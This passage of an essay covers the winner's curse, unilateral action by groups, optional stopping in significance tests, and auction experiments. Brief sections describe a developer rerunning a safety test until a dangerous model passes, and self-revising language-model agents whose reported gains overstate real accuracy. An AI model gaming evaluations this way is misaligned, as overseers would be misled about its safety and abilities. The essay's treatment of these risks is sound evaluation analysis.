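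The theorem doesn't show that rational actors will find the best rule. If every nation expects the others to go ahead whatever the evidence, its own choice makes no difference, so going ahead regardless is also an equilibrium. *A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries* (Duggan and Martinelli, 1998) points out equilibria of this kind in voting. Armstrong adds that actors with different roles might do better than they could with any common rule.

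### Evidence that is only favourable or unfavourable

Much of the theory comes from work on juries. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, showed that voting according to one's own evidence is not rational in general, even if all voters want the same thing. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, applied this to juries that must be unanimous to convict. On such a jury, any one juror can prevent a conviction, just as any one member of a research group can publish a dangerous discovery.

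Bostrom and colleagues imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV and must decide whether to publish. Suppose there are 15 of them, and publishing is as likely to do good as to do the same amount of harm. Each scientist has a private signal, favourable or unfavourable, that is right 75 percent of the time. The signals are independent once we know whether publishing would do good.

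If all 15 scientists publish when their signals are favourable, a scientist with a favourable signal affects the outcome only if the other 14 signals are unfavourable. Each favourable signal triples the odds that publishing is good, and each unfavourable one divides them by three. In that case, the odds are therefore 3¹³ to one (about 1.6 million to one) against publishing being good. The scientist should stay silent, so everyone acting on their own signal is not an equilibrium.

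Never publishing isn't one either. If the others would stay silent whatever their signals, their silence reveals nothing, and a scientist with a favourable signal should publish because it is right 75 percent of the time. (This would change if a harmful publication did more than three times as much harm as a good one does good. Even a lone scientist should then stay silent.)

In the equilibrium that treats all the scientists alike, those with favourable signals publish with some probability r between zero and one. They will randomise only if publishing and staying silent are equally good, which requires

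0.75 × (1 − 0.75r)¹⁴ = 0.25 × (1 − 0.25r)¹⁴

The left-hand side is the chance, if publishing is good, that a given scientist has a favourable signal and nobody else publishes. The right-hand side is the same chance if publishing is harmful. Solving for r gives 0.145, so each scientist with a favourable signal publishes about 15 percent of the time.

| Scientists | Chance of publishing on a favourable signal | Harmful discovery published | Beneficial discovery withheld | Average error | Average error if naive |
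|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 100% | 44% | 6% | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | 43% | 43% | 14% | 29% | 38% |
| 15 | 15% | 43% | 18% | 30% | 49% |
| Very many | near 0% | 42% | 19% | 31% | 50% |

As the group grows, r shrinks towards (2 ln 3)/N. The average number of scientists who publish therefore approaches 0.25 × 2 ln 3, or 0.55, if the discovery is harmful, and 1.65 if it is good. The chance that nobody publishes approaches e^(−0.55), or 58 percent, for a harmful discovery, so somebody publishes it 42 percent of the time. For a good discovery, the chance that nobody publishes approaches e^(−1.65), or 19 percent.

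Rational scientists avoid the near-certain mistake of a large naive group, but they still do worse than one scientist deciding for everyone. If the other 14 leave the decision to that scientist, the average error is 25 percent. This is also an equilibrium. A scientist with a favourable signal who knew the decider had declined would have one signal for and one against, and so no reason to intervene. A majority vote among the 15 would be wrong less than 2 percent of the time.

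In a jury, publishing corresponds to voting for acquittal, so a very large jury that must be unanimous to convict, with equally accurate signals, would acquit 42 percent of guilty defendants and convict 19 percent of innocent ones. Jurors who voted only on their own evidence would almost never convict an innocent person. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's rational jurors sometimes vote to convict against their own evidence, because they reason that their vote matters only if everyone else has voted to convict. As a result, a larger jury may convict more innocent people.

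These results assume that jurors can't talk to each other before voting. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) shows that when the model allows for mistrials or communication, there are conditions under which it is an equilibrium for jurors to vote according to their own evidence, and that unanimity then works better than any other voting rule. Duggan and Martinelli note that if each juror's evidence is simply favourable or unfavourable, one non-binding straw vote is enough to share all of it. The scientists could therefore count their signals before anyone decided whether to publish.

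### The trouble with randomising

Armstrong proves that, when the best common rule involves chance, one actor alone can change any of its own probabilities between zero and one without affecting the average payoff. A scientist following such a rule is therefore indifferent between publishing and staying silent, and has no reason to publish exactly 15 percent of the time. But if all 15 scientists reasoned this way and published on every favourable signal, somebody would publish a harmful discovery 99 percent of the time.

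Emmons and colleagues give an example with two self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. If both taxis must follow the same rule, the best rule is for each to toss a coin. Neither can do better by changing its rule alone, but if one starts to favour the passengers going home, the other should take those going to work. In 36 to 60 percent of randomly generated games with two to five players, depending on the size of the game, the best common rule that Emmons and colleagues found involved chance.

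Duggan and Martinelli regard the need to randomise as an undesirable result of allowing only two signals. If evidence can have any strength, actors can use a threshold, as in the normal model, and only an actor whose evidence is exactly at the threshold is indifferent. The scientists could match the results in the table by publishing only when their evidence is in the strongest 15 percent of favourable evidence, even if it is no more reliable than the rest.

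### Whether strong evidence is possible

Larger groups of careful actors do better when they use thresholds and their errors are normal, but slightly worse when each actor receives one of only two possible signals. The results differ because one actor's evidence can be much stronger with normal errors. An estimate of +1.84 sd is then 40 times as likely for an action worth +1 sd as for one worth −1 sd, and an estimate of +3 sd is about 400 times as likely. A large group can therefore set a high threshold and still expect somebody to pass it if the action is good. With a thousand actors, the average payoff reaches about 0.38, close to the 0.40 they would get with perfect knowledge. In the example with 15 scientists, a favourable signal from one of them only triples the odds, and adding more scientists doesn't change that.

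Duggan and Martinelli prove that some error remains under unanimity, however large the jury, if the evidence meets a condition that limits its strength. Evidence with normally distributed errors doesn't meet this condition. In *Convergence results for unanimous voting*, Martinelli (2002) found that the requirement for voters under unanimity to reach the right decision as their number grows without limit is equivalent to the one Milgrom found in 1979 for auctions to combine the bidders' information.

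The good results for large groups therefore depend on extreme estimates being trustworthy. If errors follow the heavy-tailed Student-t distribution from earlier, no estimate is more than 34 times as likely for an action worth +1 sd as for one worth −1 sd. An estimate of +10 sd is only about twice as likely, because it is probably a blunder whichever value is true. Real assessors can blunder, so a group of a thousand would probably gain much less from a high threshold than the normal model suggests.

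### What the actors need to know

The best threshold rises slowly with N, so small mistakes about the number of actors do little harm. Ten actors who think there are five lose about 5 percent of their average payoff. Large mistakes in either direction do much more harm. If twenty nations each believe there is only one other and use a threshold of 0.54, an action worth −1 sd goes ahead 72 percent of the time, and their average payoff is 0.18 instead of 0.35. If two nations believe there are twenty, they miss so many good actions that their average payoff falls from 0.31 to 0.19.

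They also need to know how accurate their estimates are, because if they underestimate their errors, they will correct too little. Suppose the five nations use the 11.3 billion threshold, but their errors have a standard deviation of 20 billion instead of 10. The project worth −10 billion then goes ahead 54 percent of the time instead of 8. The right threshold would be about 22 billion.

Wrongly assuming that errors are independent does less damage. If half the variance of the five nations' errors is shared, the best threshold is about 8 billion. Nations that still use 11.3 billion are somewhat too cautious, but lose only about 3 percent of their average payoff. Armstrong's theorem requires the actors to be interchangeable, but doesn't require their errors to be independent. *Extending the Condorcet Jury Theorem to a general dependent jury* (Peleg and Zamir, 2010) likewise uses McLennan's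 result to study equilibria for juries with any kind of dependence.

The actors' goals also matter. Emmons and colleagues show that the best common rule is still nearly an equilibrium if the actors' payoffs are nearly the same. But a scientist may get credit for publishing even when somebody else publishes too, so the choice can affect the scientist's payoff even when it isn't decisive. A scientist who cares enough about the credit will publish despite expecting harm.

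Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually carry out such calculations, because they have limited computing power and the values at stake are rarely simple numbers. They note that letting the tallest actor decide does nearly as well as the best threshold. Over all actions, five actors average 0.28 when the tallest decides and 0.33 when they use the threshold. Letting the tallest decide achieves a little over half of the threshold's improvement on naive action.

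### When the others don't reason alike

People seem to use some of this reasoning. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000), groups of three or six people made jury-like decisions. When conviction had to be unanimous, many subjects voted to convict even though their own evidence pointed to innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer predict. But the groups' decisions fit the theory less well than the individual votes did. An actor can't assume that everyone else is making the right correction.

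The less careful the others are, the more careful an actor should be. For one of five nations, with true values and errors that both have a standard deviation of 10 billion dollars, the best threshold is:

| What the other four nations do | Best threshold for the fifth |
|---|---|
| Never act | 0 |
| Act on estimates above 11.3 billion | 11.3 billion |
| Act on estimates above zero | 33 billion |

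If the other four nations never act, their inaction provides no information and the fifth can rely on its own estimate. If they are naive, their inaction means that all four estimates are negative, and only an extraordinarily favourable estimate could outweigh them. A nation in a group with four naive ones should therefore almost never act. This caution raises the group's average payoff only from 0.21 to 0.23, because the careful nation can't stop the others from making mistakes.

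Nations can also correct too much. If all five are careful but each believes that the other four are naive, each acts only on an estimate above 33 billion, and they miss nearly every good project. Their average payoff is 0.07, a third of what they would get if none of them corrected at all.

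## One actor who keeps reassessing the same risk

Even if only one nation could cool the planet, it could face the same risk as a large group of nations by asking the same question again and again. Suppose the cooling is worth −1 sd, and each year the government commissions a report from a new team with new data and acts on the first favourable one. M independent reports then carry the same risk as M naive nations in the model of Bostrom and colleagues, so the government is almost certain to go ahead within twenty years.

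Repeated assessment is dangerous here because the government can reconsider after every unfavourable report, but one favourable report settles the decision. The government cools the planet whether it approves in the first year or after nineteen refusals. If it could reverse the cooling without harm or expense and took the next report equally seriously, a mistake would usually last only a year.

An AI developer could do the same with a safety test. If the test wrongly passes a dangerous model 5 percent of the time, and the developer reruns it with fresh questions until the model passes, the model has a 40 percent chance of passing within ten attempts.

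### Keeping the old evidence

The government's mistake is to ignore its earlier reports. Suppose it instead averages all the reports so far and acts as soon as the average is above zero. The average of n reports has a standard deviation of 1/√n, so it is wrongly favourable with probability Pₙ = Φ(−√n). That is 16 percent for one report, 2.3 percent for four and 0.13 percent for nine.

The government can act in any year, however, so what matters is the chance that the average is *ever* above zero. Simply adding up the yearly chances would count some histories several times. Spitzer's identity, a theorem about sums of independent random amounts, gives the exact answer:

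chance of never acting = exp(−(P₁/1 + P₂/2 + P₃/3 + …))

The sum in the brackets is 0.159 + 0.039 + 0.014 + 0.006 + …, or about 0.222, and exp(−0.222) is 0.80. The government therefore has only a 20 percent chance of ever cooling the planet, even if it keeps commissioning reports forever.

| Reports so far | Acts on any favourable report | Acts if the average of all reports is favourable |
|---|---|---|
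| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 29% | 19% |
| 5 | 58% | 20% |
| 20 | 97% | 20% |
| No limit | 100% | 20% |

Most of the remaining risk comes from the first report, because there is nothing yet to average it with. Averaging protects less well against milder harm. The government would eventually carry out a project worth −0.5 sd in 47 percent of cases, and one worth −0.1 sd in 87 percent.

Even so, extra reports help a government that averages them. If the true values of projects vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, its average payoff is about 0.32, compared with 0.28 for a government that commissions one report. It carries out about 40 percent of the harmful projects instead of 25 percent, but most of the additional ones are only slightly harmful, and it eventually carries out all the good ones instead of 75 percent. A government that always acts on its latest report eventually carries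 out every project, so its average payoff is zero. Waiting for five reports before deciding would give a higher average payoff than any of these, 0.36, if the delay did no harm.

Real reassessments are rarely independent, because a ministry tends to use the same models each time. If half the variance of each report's error comes from an error that all the reports share, the chance that the average is ever favourable rises only from 20 to 23 percent. The government that acts on any favourable report tends to take longer to act, but is still certain to do so eventually.

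### Testing until the result is significant

In what statisticians call *optional stopping*, researchers use their results so far to decide whether to collect more data. A researcher comparing two treatments usually declares a difference if equally good treatments would produce one at least as large less than 5 percent of the time. That 5 percent is the *false-positive rate* for a single test at a sample size fixed in advance.

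Armitage, McPherson and Rowe set out in 1969 to calculate how quickly repeated tests raise this rate, using binomial, normal and exponential data. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) credits them with finding that the rate keeps rising. The middle column below shows the rates for normal data from Pocock (1978), *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*. The last column shows what the rates would be if each test used only new data.

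| Tests at the 5 percent level | False-positive rate, all data so far | False-positive rate, new data each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 10% |
| 5 | 14% | 23% |
| 10 | 19% | 40% |
| 20 | 25% | 64% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 53% | nearly 100% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% |

Keeping the old data slows the increase a great deal but doesn't stop it. The cooling example had a 20 percent limit because the government's threshold stays 1 sd above the true value while its average settles down, so a late mistake becomes very unlikely. In a significance test of two equally good treatments, however, the true difference is zero, and the difference needed for significance shrinks towards zero as the data accumulate. Random variation shrinks at the same rate, so it can always cross the threshold and produce a false positive. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes a researcher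 who stops at the first significant result as predestined to make this error.

Pocock reported a survey of cancer trials in which 33 of 40 investigators had analysed results while the trial was still running, and 22 of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules had none. He also worked through a lymphoma trial as if its organisers had planned five analyses. At the last one, tumours had responded in 31 of 59 patients on three drugs and 23 of 67 on two. The difference is significant at the 5 percent level as a single test but not after allowing for five, and he called the three-drug result interesting but inconclusive.

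Companies that test website changes have the same temptation, since they can watch the results arrive. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) simulated users who wait until they have enough data according to a sample-size calculation. With 10,000 observations, their false-positive rate was still more than twice the intended 5 percent.

### How often a Bayesian is misled

Someone who updates correctly by Bayes' theorem has some protection however often they reassess the risk. Suppose a project is either good or harmful, and let the *likelihood ratio* be how many times more probable the evidence so far is if the project is good than if it is harmful. Every sequence of evidence that brings this ratio to 20 or more for the first time is at least 20 times as probable if the project is good. The combined probability of all these sequences can't exceed 1 if the project is good, so it can't exceed 1/20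 if the project is harmful. By the same argument, the ratio for a harmful project reaches any given level k with probability at most 1/k, even with unlimited reassessment.

Suppose the cooling is worth either +1 sd or −1 sd, with equal chances beforehand. If it is harmful, a government that averages its reports and waits for odds of 20 to 1 in favour will carry it out less than 2 percent of the time, which is within the limit of 5 percent. If it is good, the government needs only two or three reports on average. If just one project in ten were good, 90 percent confidence would require a likelihood ratio of 81, and at most one harmful project in 81 would ever reach it.

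Many Bayesians conclude that the stopping rule is irrelevant. If researchers decide whether to continue only by looking at the data they already have, their decision adds no information about which hypothesis is true, so the same data lead to the same conclusion whatever the researchers planned. Critics reply that a researcher who planned to continue until the results looked good was more likely to produce misleading results, and that a sound method should account for this.

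In 2014 the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder defended the Bayesian position with a simulation, which *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2017) describes and extends. Half of his simulated experiments had no effect and half had an effect drawn from the prior. He stopped each one when the odds reached 10 to 1 either way, or after 25 observations. The odds were still *calibrated*, meaning that among experiments ending with odds of about 10 to 1 for an effect, about ten had an effect for every one that didn't. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) proves that this holds for any stopping rule in simple cases like this one.

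De Heide and Grünwald accept the result but object that it depends on the effects being drawn from the same prior that the analysis uses. In practice, most researchers choose a conventional prior for convenience, and few would bet on it. Calibration on average over such a prior is little evidence of calibration at any particular effect size. In the cooling example, the government that averages its reports does well over all projects if their values vary as assumed, but it still carries out 87 percent of those worth −0.1 sd. If most real projects were like that, it would often carry out projects it should reject.

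A completely flat prior removes the protection. A Bayesian who starts with one and stops once 97.5 percent sure that a treatment helps is using the upper threshold of the 5 percent significance test. Given enough data, they will eventually become that sure that a worthless treatment helps. Someone whose prior is right can therefore ignore the stopping rule, but someone with a bad prior is more likely to be misled the more often they look.

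### Error budgets and always-valid tests

The older remedy is to divide a fixed allowance for false positives among a planned number of tests. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson showed that ten tests at a level of 1.07 percent have a combined false-positive rate of 5 percent. He also insisted that researchers fix the number and timing of the tests beforehand. Pocock's levels are 1.58 percent for five tests and 0.75 percent for twenty. In *Interim Analysis*, DeMets and Lan (1994) describe a more flexible approach, in which a function chosen in advance determines how much of the allowance a trial may have used by each stage.

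The government that judges each report separately could also limit its total risk by raising its threshold. If it plans five reports and wants to be no more likely to go ahead with a project worth −1 sd than it would be with a single report, it should act only on an estimate above 0.83 sd. For twenty reports, the threshold is 1.38 sd. A government that intends to reconsider the question indefinitely can't set a threshold this way, because it has no fixed number of reports.

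An *always-valid* test stays within its error limit no matter when the researcher stops. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) applies one to AI agents that revise their own instructions and must decide whether to keep each revision. The old and new versions answer the same questions, and the test counts only those that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. If the new version is no better, it has at most an even chance of winning each of these. The test starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and repeatedly bets half of it on the new version, so the stake grows by half after a win and halves after a loss. The agent adopts the revision if the stake reaches 20. Eight straight wins are enough, but a single loss raises the number of wins needed to ten.

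The stake is also a likelihood ratio, comparing a version that wins three quarters of the disagreements with one that wins half. If a revision is no better, its stake therefore reaches 20 at most 5 percent of the time. This limit applies to each revision separately, so an agent that tests a hundred such revisions may still adopt up to five on average.

This freedom to stop at any time reduces statistical power. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulates a school study in which an always-valid test detected a real effect 48 percent of the time by 400 pupils per group and 92 percent of the time by 1,000. Someone who knows in advance when they will check the data can usually get more power by spreading an error budget across those checks.

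### AI systems that select their own revisions

Agents that revise themselves usually keep any change that raises their score on a small set of questions. ZayxShawn tested this *greedy* rule on small Qwen language models, reusing the same 40 questions every round. When no real improvement was available, the agents adopted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72 to 100 percent of them failed to raise accuracy on a separate set of questions. The weakest model's accuracy fell by 4.9 percentage points. Agents that used the betting test adopted almost no changes and kept their original accuracy.

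In October 2026, Hu and Tang published a larger study, *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. In each round, Qwen models wrote four revisions of their current instruction, scored them on 16, 64 or 256 reused questions, and kept the best revision if it beat the current instruction. Hu and Tang measured real accuracy on another 600 questions that were never used for selection. They preregistered their hypotheses and ran eight repetitions in each of four settings, which covered classifying questions (TREC), sorting bank customers' queries (Banking77) and school mathematics (GSM8K).

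The final score of the greedy runs was 13 to 20 points above real accuracy with 16 questions, but only 1 to 5 points above with 256. On the bank queries, the scores of the greedy runs with 16 questions rose by 12.5 points while real accuracy fell by 0.6, which is within the margin of error. Using more questions also increased the real gain on TREC, from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller model, but not on mathematics.

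Hu and Tang compared greedy acceptance with three stricter rules: a conventional 5 percent significance test, a rule that shrank the measured gains using a prior from pilot runs, and a rule that chose a revision on half the questions and confirmed it on the other half. None reliably improved on greedy acceptance over whole runs. With 16 questions, the shrinkage rule ended 2.1 points behind on average and the confirmation rule 1.6, though neither difference was clearly more than chance. On TREC, the significance test finished 7.4 and 12.3 points behind for the two models because it also rejected most of the real improvements.

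Reusing the questions may explain why greedy acceptance did fairly well. When the questions stay the same, a revision that won by luck keeps its lucky score, and later revisions have to beat it. New questions each round would remove that advantage, and a slightly worse revision could easily replace the winner. Hu and Tang call this possible effect *lock-in*. Consistent with it, revisions that replaced an earlier winner overstated their gains by an average of 5.2 points with 16 questions, compared with the 9.7 predicted by Hu and Tang's model for fresh questions. They don't claim to have shown the cause, and drawing new questions each round did not raise the final gain in the one setting where they tried it. The harm ZayxShawn found also appeared in Hu and Tang's exploratory runs but not in their registered ones.

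The overstatement also occurs with more sophisticated loops and better starting points. When the newer Qwen3.5-4B started from an already competent instruction, the reported gains in runs with 16 questions were 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, but real accuracy fell by 2.2 points on TREC and did not change on Banking77. With GEPA, a widely used program for improving instructions, the reported gain on TREC with 16 questions was 38.8 points, while the real gain was 19.2.

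All these loops select short instructions for accuracy, so they can't show how often developers rerun safety tests until a model passes, or how much that would inflate the results. The findings do suggest keeping some questions out of the selection process. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias from the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. That error is still about as large as a typical gain, and they estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

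## Laboratory experiments on the winner's curse

Hu and Tang kept 600 questions aside, so they could check how far a revision's score overstated its accuracy. Similarly, economists in the laboratory set the true value of the object for sale, so they know exactly how much a winning bidder has overpaid. This is very hard to establish for an oil tract.

### Jars of coins

Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), in *I Won the Auction But Don't Want the Prize*, ran the first experiment of this kind with 419 business students at Boston University. Each of twelve classes bid in four sealed-bid auctions, for 800 pennies, 160 nickels, 200 large paper clips worth four cents each and 400 small ones worth two cents each. Every lot was worth $8, which the students didn't know. The highest bidder paid their bid and received the lot's value. The students also wrote their best estimate of each lot's value, with a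 $2 prize for the closest.

The students' estimates averaged $5.13, below the prize's actual value of $8, yet the winning bid averaged $10.01, so winners lost about $2 on average. The researchers told each class how many people were competing, from 4 to 26, and then calculated the average winning bid over all the groups of that size that the class could have formed. This average was above $8 in 26 of the 48 auctions.

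The students' bids depended mostly on their own estimates. If a student's range of plausible values was a dollar wider, the bid was only three cents lower, other things being equal, and the number of competitors made no significant difference. The winning bid, however, rose by about 18 cents with each extra bidder, because larger groups were more likely to include a very high bid. Bazerman and Samuelson treat such figures as rough, since a handful of wildly inflated bids strongly influenced them. The students also had no chance to learn from their mistakes, because they saw no results until the experiment was over.

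### Small and large groups

Kagel and Levin gave bidders that chance. Their auctions followed the rules of the four-bidder oil example, in which every estimate lies within a known distance of the true value. Participants started with some cash, kept their profits, paid for their losses and had to leave if they went bankrupt. After each auction they saw every bid, the estimate it was based on and the true value.

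Beginners did badly even after two or three practice rounds. Kagel and Levin report that winners made a profit in only 17 percent of the first nine auctions and 40 percent of the participants went bankrupt. Fifty-nine percent of all bids, and 82 percent of the highest bids, were above the level at which the bidder with the highest estimate would break even, so a few reckless people can't explain the losses.

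Kagel and Levin (1986), in *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions*, then tested people who had taken part in at least one earlier experiment:

| Bidders | Average profit per auction | Equilibrium prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners, first nine auctions | −$2.57 | $1.90 |
| Some experience, groups of 3 or 4 | $4.32 | $7.48 |
| Some experience, groups of 6 or 7 | −$0.54 | $4.82 |

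The 1986 paper describes equilibrium theory as accurate for the small groups. That seems generous, since the winners made a profit but it was less than 60 percent of what the theory predicted. In larger groups the same people lost money. They bid more aggressively when they had more rivals, instead of allowing for a larger overestimate.

To test the theory that a seller gains by publishing information, Kagel and Levin also announced the lowest of the bidders' estimates. In small groups the price rose by 38 percent of the predicted increase. In large groups it fell by $1.79, although the theory predicted a rise of $1.78, probably because the highest bidders had not allowed for their own overestimates of the value and so the lowest estimate came as bad news to them.

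Hansen and Lott objected in 1991 that overbidding might be rational in these experiments, because someone with only $2 left can't lose more than $2 but can still make a large profit. Kagel and Levin replied that nearly all their bidders had too much cash for overbidding to be profitable. In one of their simulations, a balance of $4.50 was enough to make it unprofitable, and 48 of their 50 bidders never had less. The objection also implies that people should overbid more in small groups, where a reckless bid is more likely to win, but in the data they overbid more in large groups.

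Other researchers removed the incentive directly. Lind and Plott ran private-value auctions alongside the common-value ones to give participants a steady income to lose. Participants also agreed to work off any remaining debts by photocopying and running errands. The results were much the same. Cox, Dinkin and Smith restored everyone's balance before each auction and found no less overbidding, though they paid participants for only a few of those auctions, which may have made them less careful.

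### Buying a company

The takeover game, which Samuelson and Bazerman introduced in 1985, can lead a single bidder into a similar mistake. A buyer makes one offer for a company. The owner knows what the company is worth, but the buyer knows only that its current value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and that it will be worth 50 percent more under new ownership. The owner sells if the offer is at least the current value.

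A deal would always create value, so it looks as though the buyer should offer something. Suppose the offer is 60. The owner accepts only if the company is worth 60 or less, so the companies that change hands at this price have an average current value of 30. They are worth 45 to the buyer, who has paid 60 and loses 15. More generally, an offer of b buys companies worth b/2 on average to their owners and 3b/4 to the buyer. The owner accepts with probability b/100, so

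average profit = (b/100) × (3b/4 − b) = −b²/400

The buyer's expected profit is negative for any offer above zero, so the buyer should offer nothing. But most people offer between 50 and 75, according to *The Origin of the Winner's Curse* (Charness and Levin, 2009). When Ball, Bazerman and Carroll asked buyers in 1991 to write down their reasoning, a typical answer was that the company is worth 50 on average, and therefore 75 to the buyer, so an offer of about 65 leaves both sides with a profit. This reasoning ignores what the buyer can infer about the company's value from the owner's acceptance.

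People might offer too much because they enjoy winning. Holt and Sherman tested this in 1994 by changing the range of values. Suppose the company is worth between 100 and 200 to its owner. An offer of 200 always succeeds and brings a company worth 225 to the buyer on average, for an average profit of 25. A naive buyer expects to get a company worth 225 whatever the offer, and so tries to pay less. An offer of 162.5 looks best to this buyer, but owners of the most valuable companies reject it, and it earns only 21.5 on average. Neglecting what acceptance reveals can therefore make people offer too little as well as too much, whereas a love of winning should only make them offer too much. Holt and Sherman found errors in both directions, depending on the range.

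### Cursed equilibrium

Eyster and Rabin's 2005 model, illustrated earlier by the auction of two wallets, covers this kind of neglect in many kinds of games. In a *cursed equilibrium*, players correctly predict how often others will take each action, but underestimate how closely those actions depend on what the others know. As Chen and colleagues explain, a player maximises a weighted average of two payoffs: the payoff if other people's actions were unrelated to their information, with weight χ (the degree of cursedness), and the true payoff, with weight 1 − χ.

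In the original takeover game, a fully cursed buyer (χ = 1) knows that an offer of b succeeds with probability b/100, but always expects to receive a company worth 75. The partly cursed buyer therefore maximises

χ × (b/100) × (75 − b) − (1 − χ) × b²/400

which gives an offer of 150χ/(1 + 3χ). That is zero for a rational buyer, 30 for one who is half cursed and 37.5 for one who is fully cursed. The theory gets the direction of the mistake right, but no degree of cursedness produces the offers of 50 to 75 that most studies find.

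Partial cursedness fits auctions better. Lind and Plott had noticed that bidders lost money even though their bids were closer to equilibrium bids than to completely naive ones. People who allow for the winner's curse, but not enough, would behave like this.

Crawford and Iriberri proposed a different explanation in 2007, based on how many steps ahead people think. The simplest players in their model don't reason strategically, those at the next level respond to the simplest players, and so on. Both theories assume that people respond sensibly to their beliefs about others, and that those beliefs cause the winner's curse.

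### The same mistake without other people

Charness and Levin tested this by removing the seller from the takeover game, so that participants had nobody to hold mistaken beliefs about. Their participants, at the University of California, Santa Barbara, saw 100 cards on a screen, numbered 0 to 99, which were then turned face down and shuffled. Each participant named a bid and picked a card. If the bid was at least as high as the number on the card, the participant paid the bid and received one and a half times the number.

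People still bid too much, averaging between 29 and 39 depending on the instructions and the order of the tasks. This is close to the 37.5 that cursed equilibrium would predict with a seller in place of the cards, so the theory may describe the mistake fairly well even though it can't be right about the cause.

Charness and Levin then made the problem much easier. In one version, half the cards were worth 0 and half were worth 99. The only sensible bids are then 0, which costs nothing, and 99, which has an even chance of gaining 49.5 or losing 99. Even a fully cursed player should bid 0 here. Most participants avoided the pointless bids in between, but many chose 99. To check whether these people just liked to gamble, the researchers offered 86 others the same choices as simple lotteries, with the possible gains and losses written out. They also repeated the tasks with values starting at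 20, so that the best bid would bring in some money:

| Task | Best choice | How often people made it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 cards, 0 to 99 | bid 0 | 8 to 40% |
| 100 cards, 20 to 119 | bid 40 | 2 to 3% |
| Cards worth 0 or 99 | bid 0 | 30 to 59% |
| The same choice as a lottery | safest lottery | 85% |
| Cards worth 20 or 119 | bid 20 | 49 to 58% |
| The same choice as a lottery | safest lottery | 75% |

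(The 2 to 3 percent is a harsh measure, since bids just above or below 40 are nearly as good. But more than 80 percent of the bids in that task were too high.)

A taste for gambling can explain why perhaps a fifth of people choose badly, but not why half do. Charness and Levin conclude that most people have trouble with *contingent reasoning*, which means working out what would be true if some future event happened, such as a bid succeeding. The lotteries remove the need for this reasoning. The comparison isn't perfect, because people chose a lottery only once but bid for 30 rounds in each task, and some may have occasionally bid 99 out of boredom. Attitudes to risk probably don't explain the curse in auctions either. In *Risk Aversion and the Winner's Curse*, Holt and Sherman (2000) designed a two-person auction in which rational bids don't depend on attitudes to risk, and participants still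 fell for the curse.

Simplifying the problem did not always save people money. With the 100 cards, someone who bids 68 loses 11.6 per round on average. With two kinds of card, someone who understands that only bids of 0 and 99 make sense, but picks 99, loses an average of 24.8.

In 2010, Ivanov, Levin and Niederle challenged the belief-based theories with auction experiments. They compared ordinary auctions with versions in which mistaken beliefs about a rival were a much less plausible explanation for the winner's curse, including one where people bid against their own earlier strategies. Behaviour differed little between the versions. Cohen and Li cite a 2025 experiment by Nagel and colleagues in which people also bid against computers imitating their own past behaviour. It produced evidence against the idea that bidders literally believe their rivals' bids are unrelated to the rivals'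 information.

Eyster and Rabin had allowed for a looser reading of their theory, in which people don't look for the connection between actions and information. The experiments with cards and computer rivals are compatible with that reading, but the theory would then need to explain when people fail to look, which seems to depend on what is uncertain. *The Common Probability Auction Puzzle* (2022) compared ordinary common-value auctions with equivalent ones in which the bidders were unsure how likely the prize was to pay out, rather than how much it was worth. In the ordinary auctions, people tended to bid more than their own naive estimate of the value. When the probability was uncertain, they tended to bid less than the equilibrium amount, and winners were less vulnerable to the curse. If people had only forgotten to consider what winning implies, they should have made about the same mistake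 in both kinds of auction.

### What experience teaches

Experience helps little in the takeover game. Ball, Bazerman and Carroll found that few buyers learned to stop making offers, even after many rounds. Charness and Levin's participants could see all their past results on the screen, but their bids hardly changed over 30 rounds.

The feedback is confusing. A buyer who always offers 60 loses money in 40 percent of rounds, makes a profit in 20 percent and buys nothing in the other 40 percent. Charness and Levin's participants often reacted sensibly to a loss, lowering their next bid 55 percent of the time and raising it 20 percent of the time. But after a round in which they bought nothing, they were twice as likely to raise their bid as to lower it, although buying nothing was the best result they could expect. Over all rounds, the increases and reductions nearly balanced.

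Average results in auctions do improve. Kagel and Levin (1989), in *First-Price Common Value Auctions*, report that early losses gave way to profits, though these were still far below the equilibrium prediction. Some of this improvement came from the worst bidders going bankrupt. Suppose six people in a group of ten earn $1 per auction on average, while the other four lose $5. The average result is a loss of $1.40, but once the four go bankrupt, it is a profit of $1, even if nobody has learned anything.

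Some people do learn with enough practice. Kagel and Levin (1999), in *Common Value Auctions with Insider Information*, found that "super-experienced" bidders had largely overcome the winner's curse and responded to changes in the auction roughly as theory predicts. But bidders can improve without learning the theory. In English auctions, experienced bidders should in theory work out what their rivals know from the prices at which they drop out. Kagel and Levin found that they followed a simpler rule of thumb, which happened to give almost the same prices with the estimates used in that experiment.

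A rule of thumb learned under one set of conditions may not work under another. The bidders who made money in groups of three or four and lost it in groups of six or seven had probably learned how much to deduct from their estimates, but not why. *A Comparison of Naive and Experienced Bidders in Common Value Offer Auctions* (Dyer, Kagel and Levin, 1989) gives a more striking example, in which construction executives bid for imaginary contracts and the lowest offer won. The executives fell for the winner's curse just as the students did, though they should have known the danger of winning a contract by underestimating its costs. In both groups, adding bidders made the curse worse, and better public information about costs had the opposite effect to the one theory predicts.

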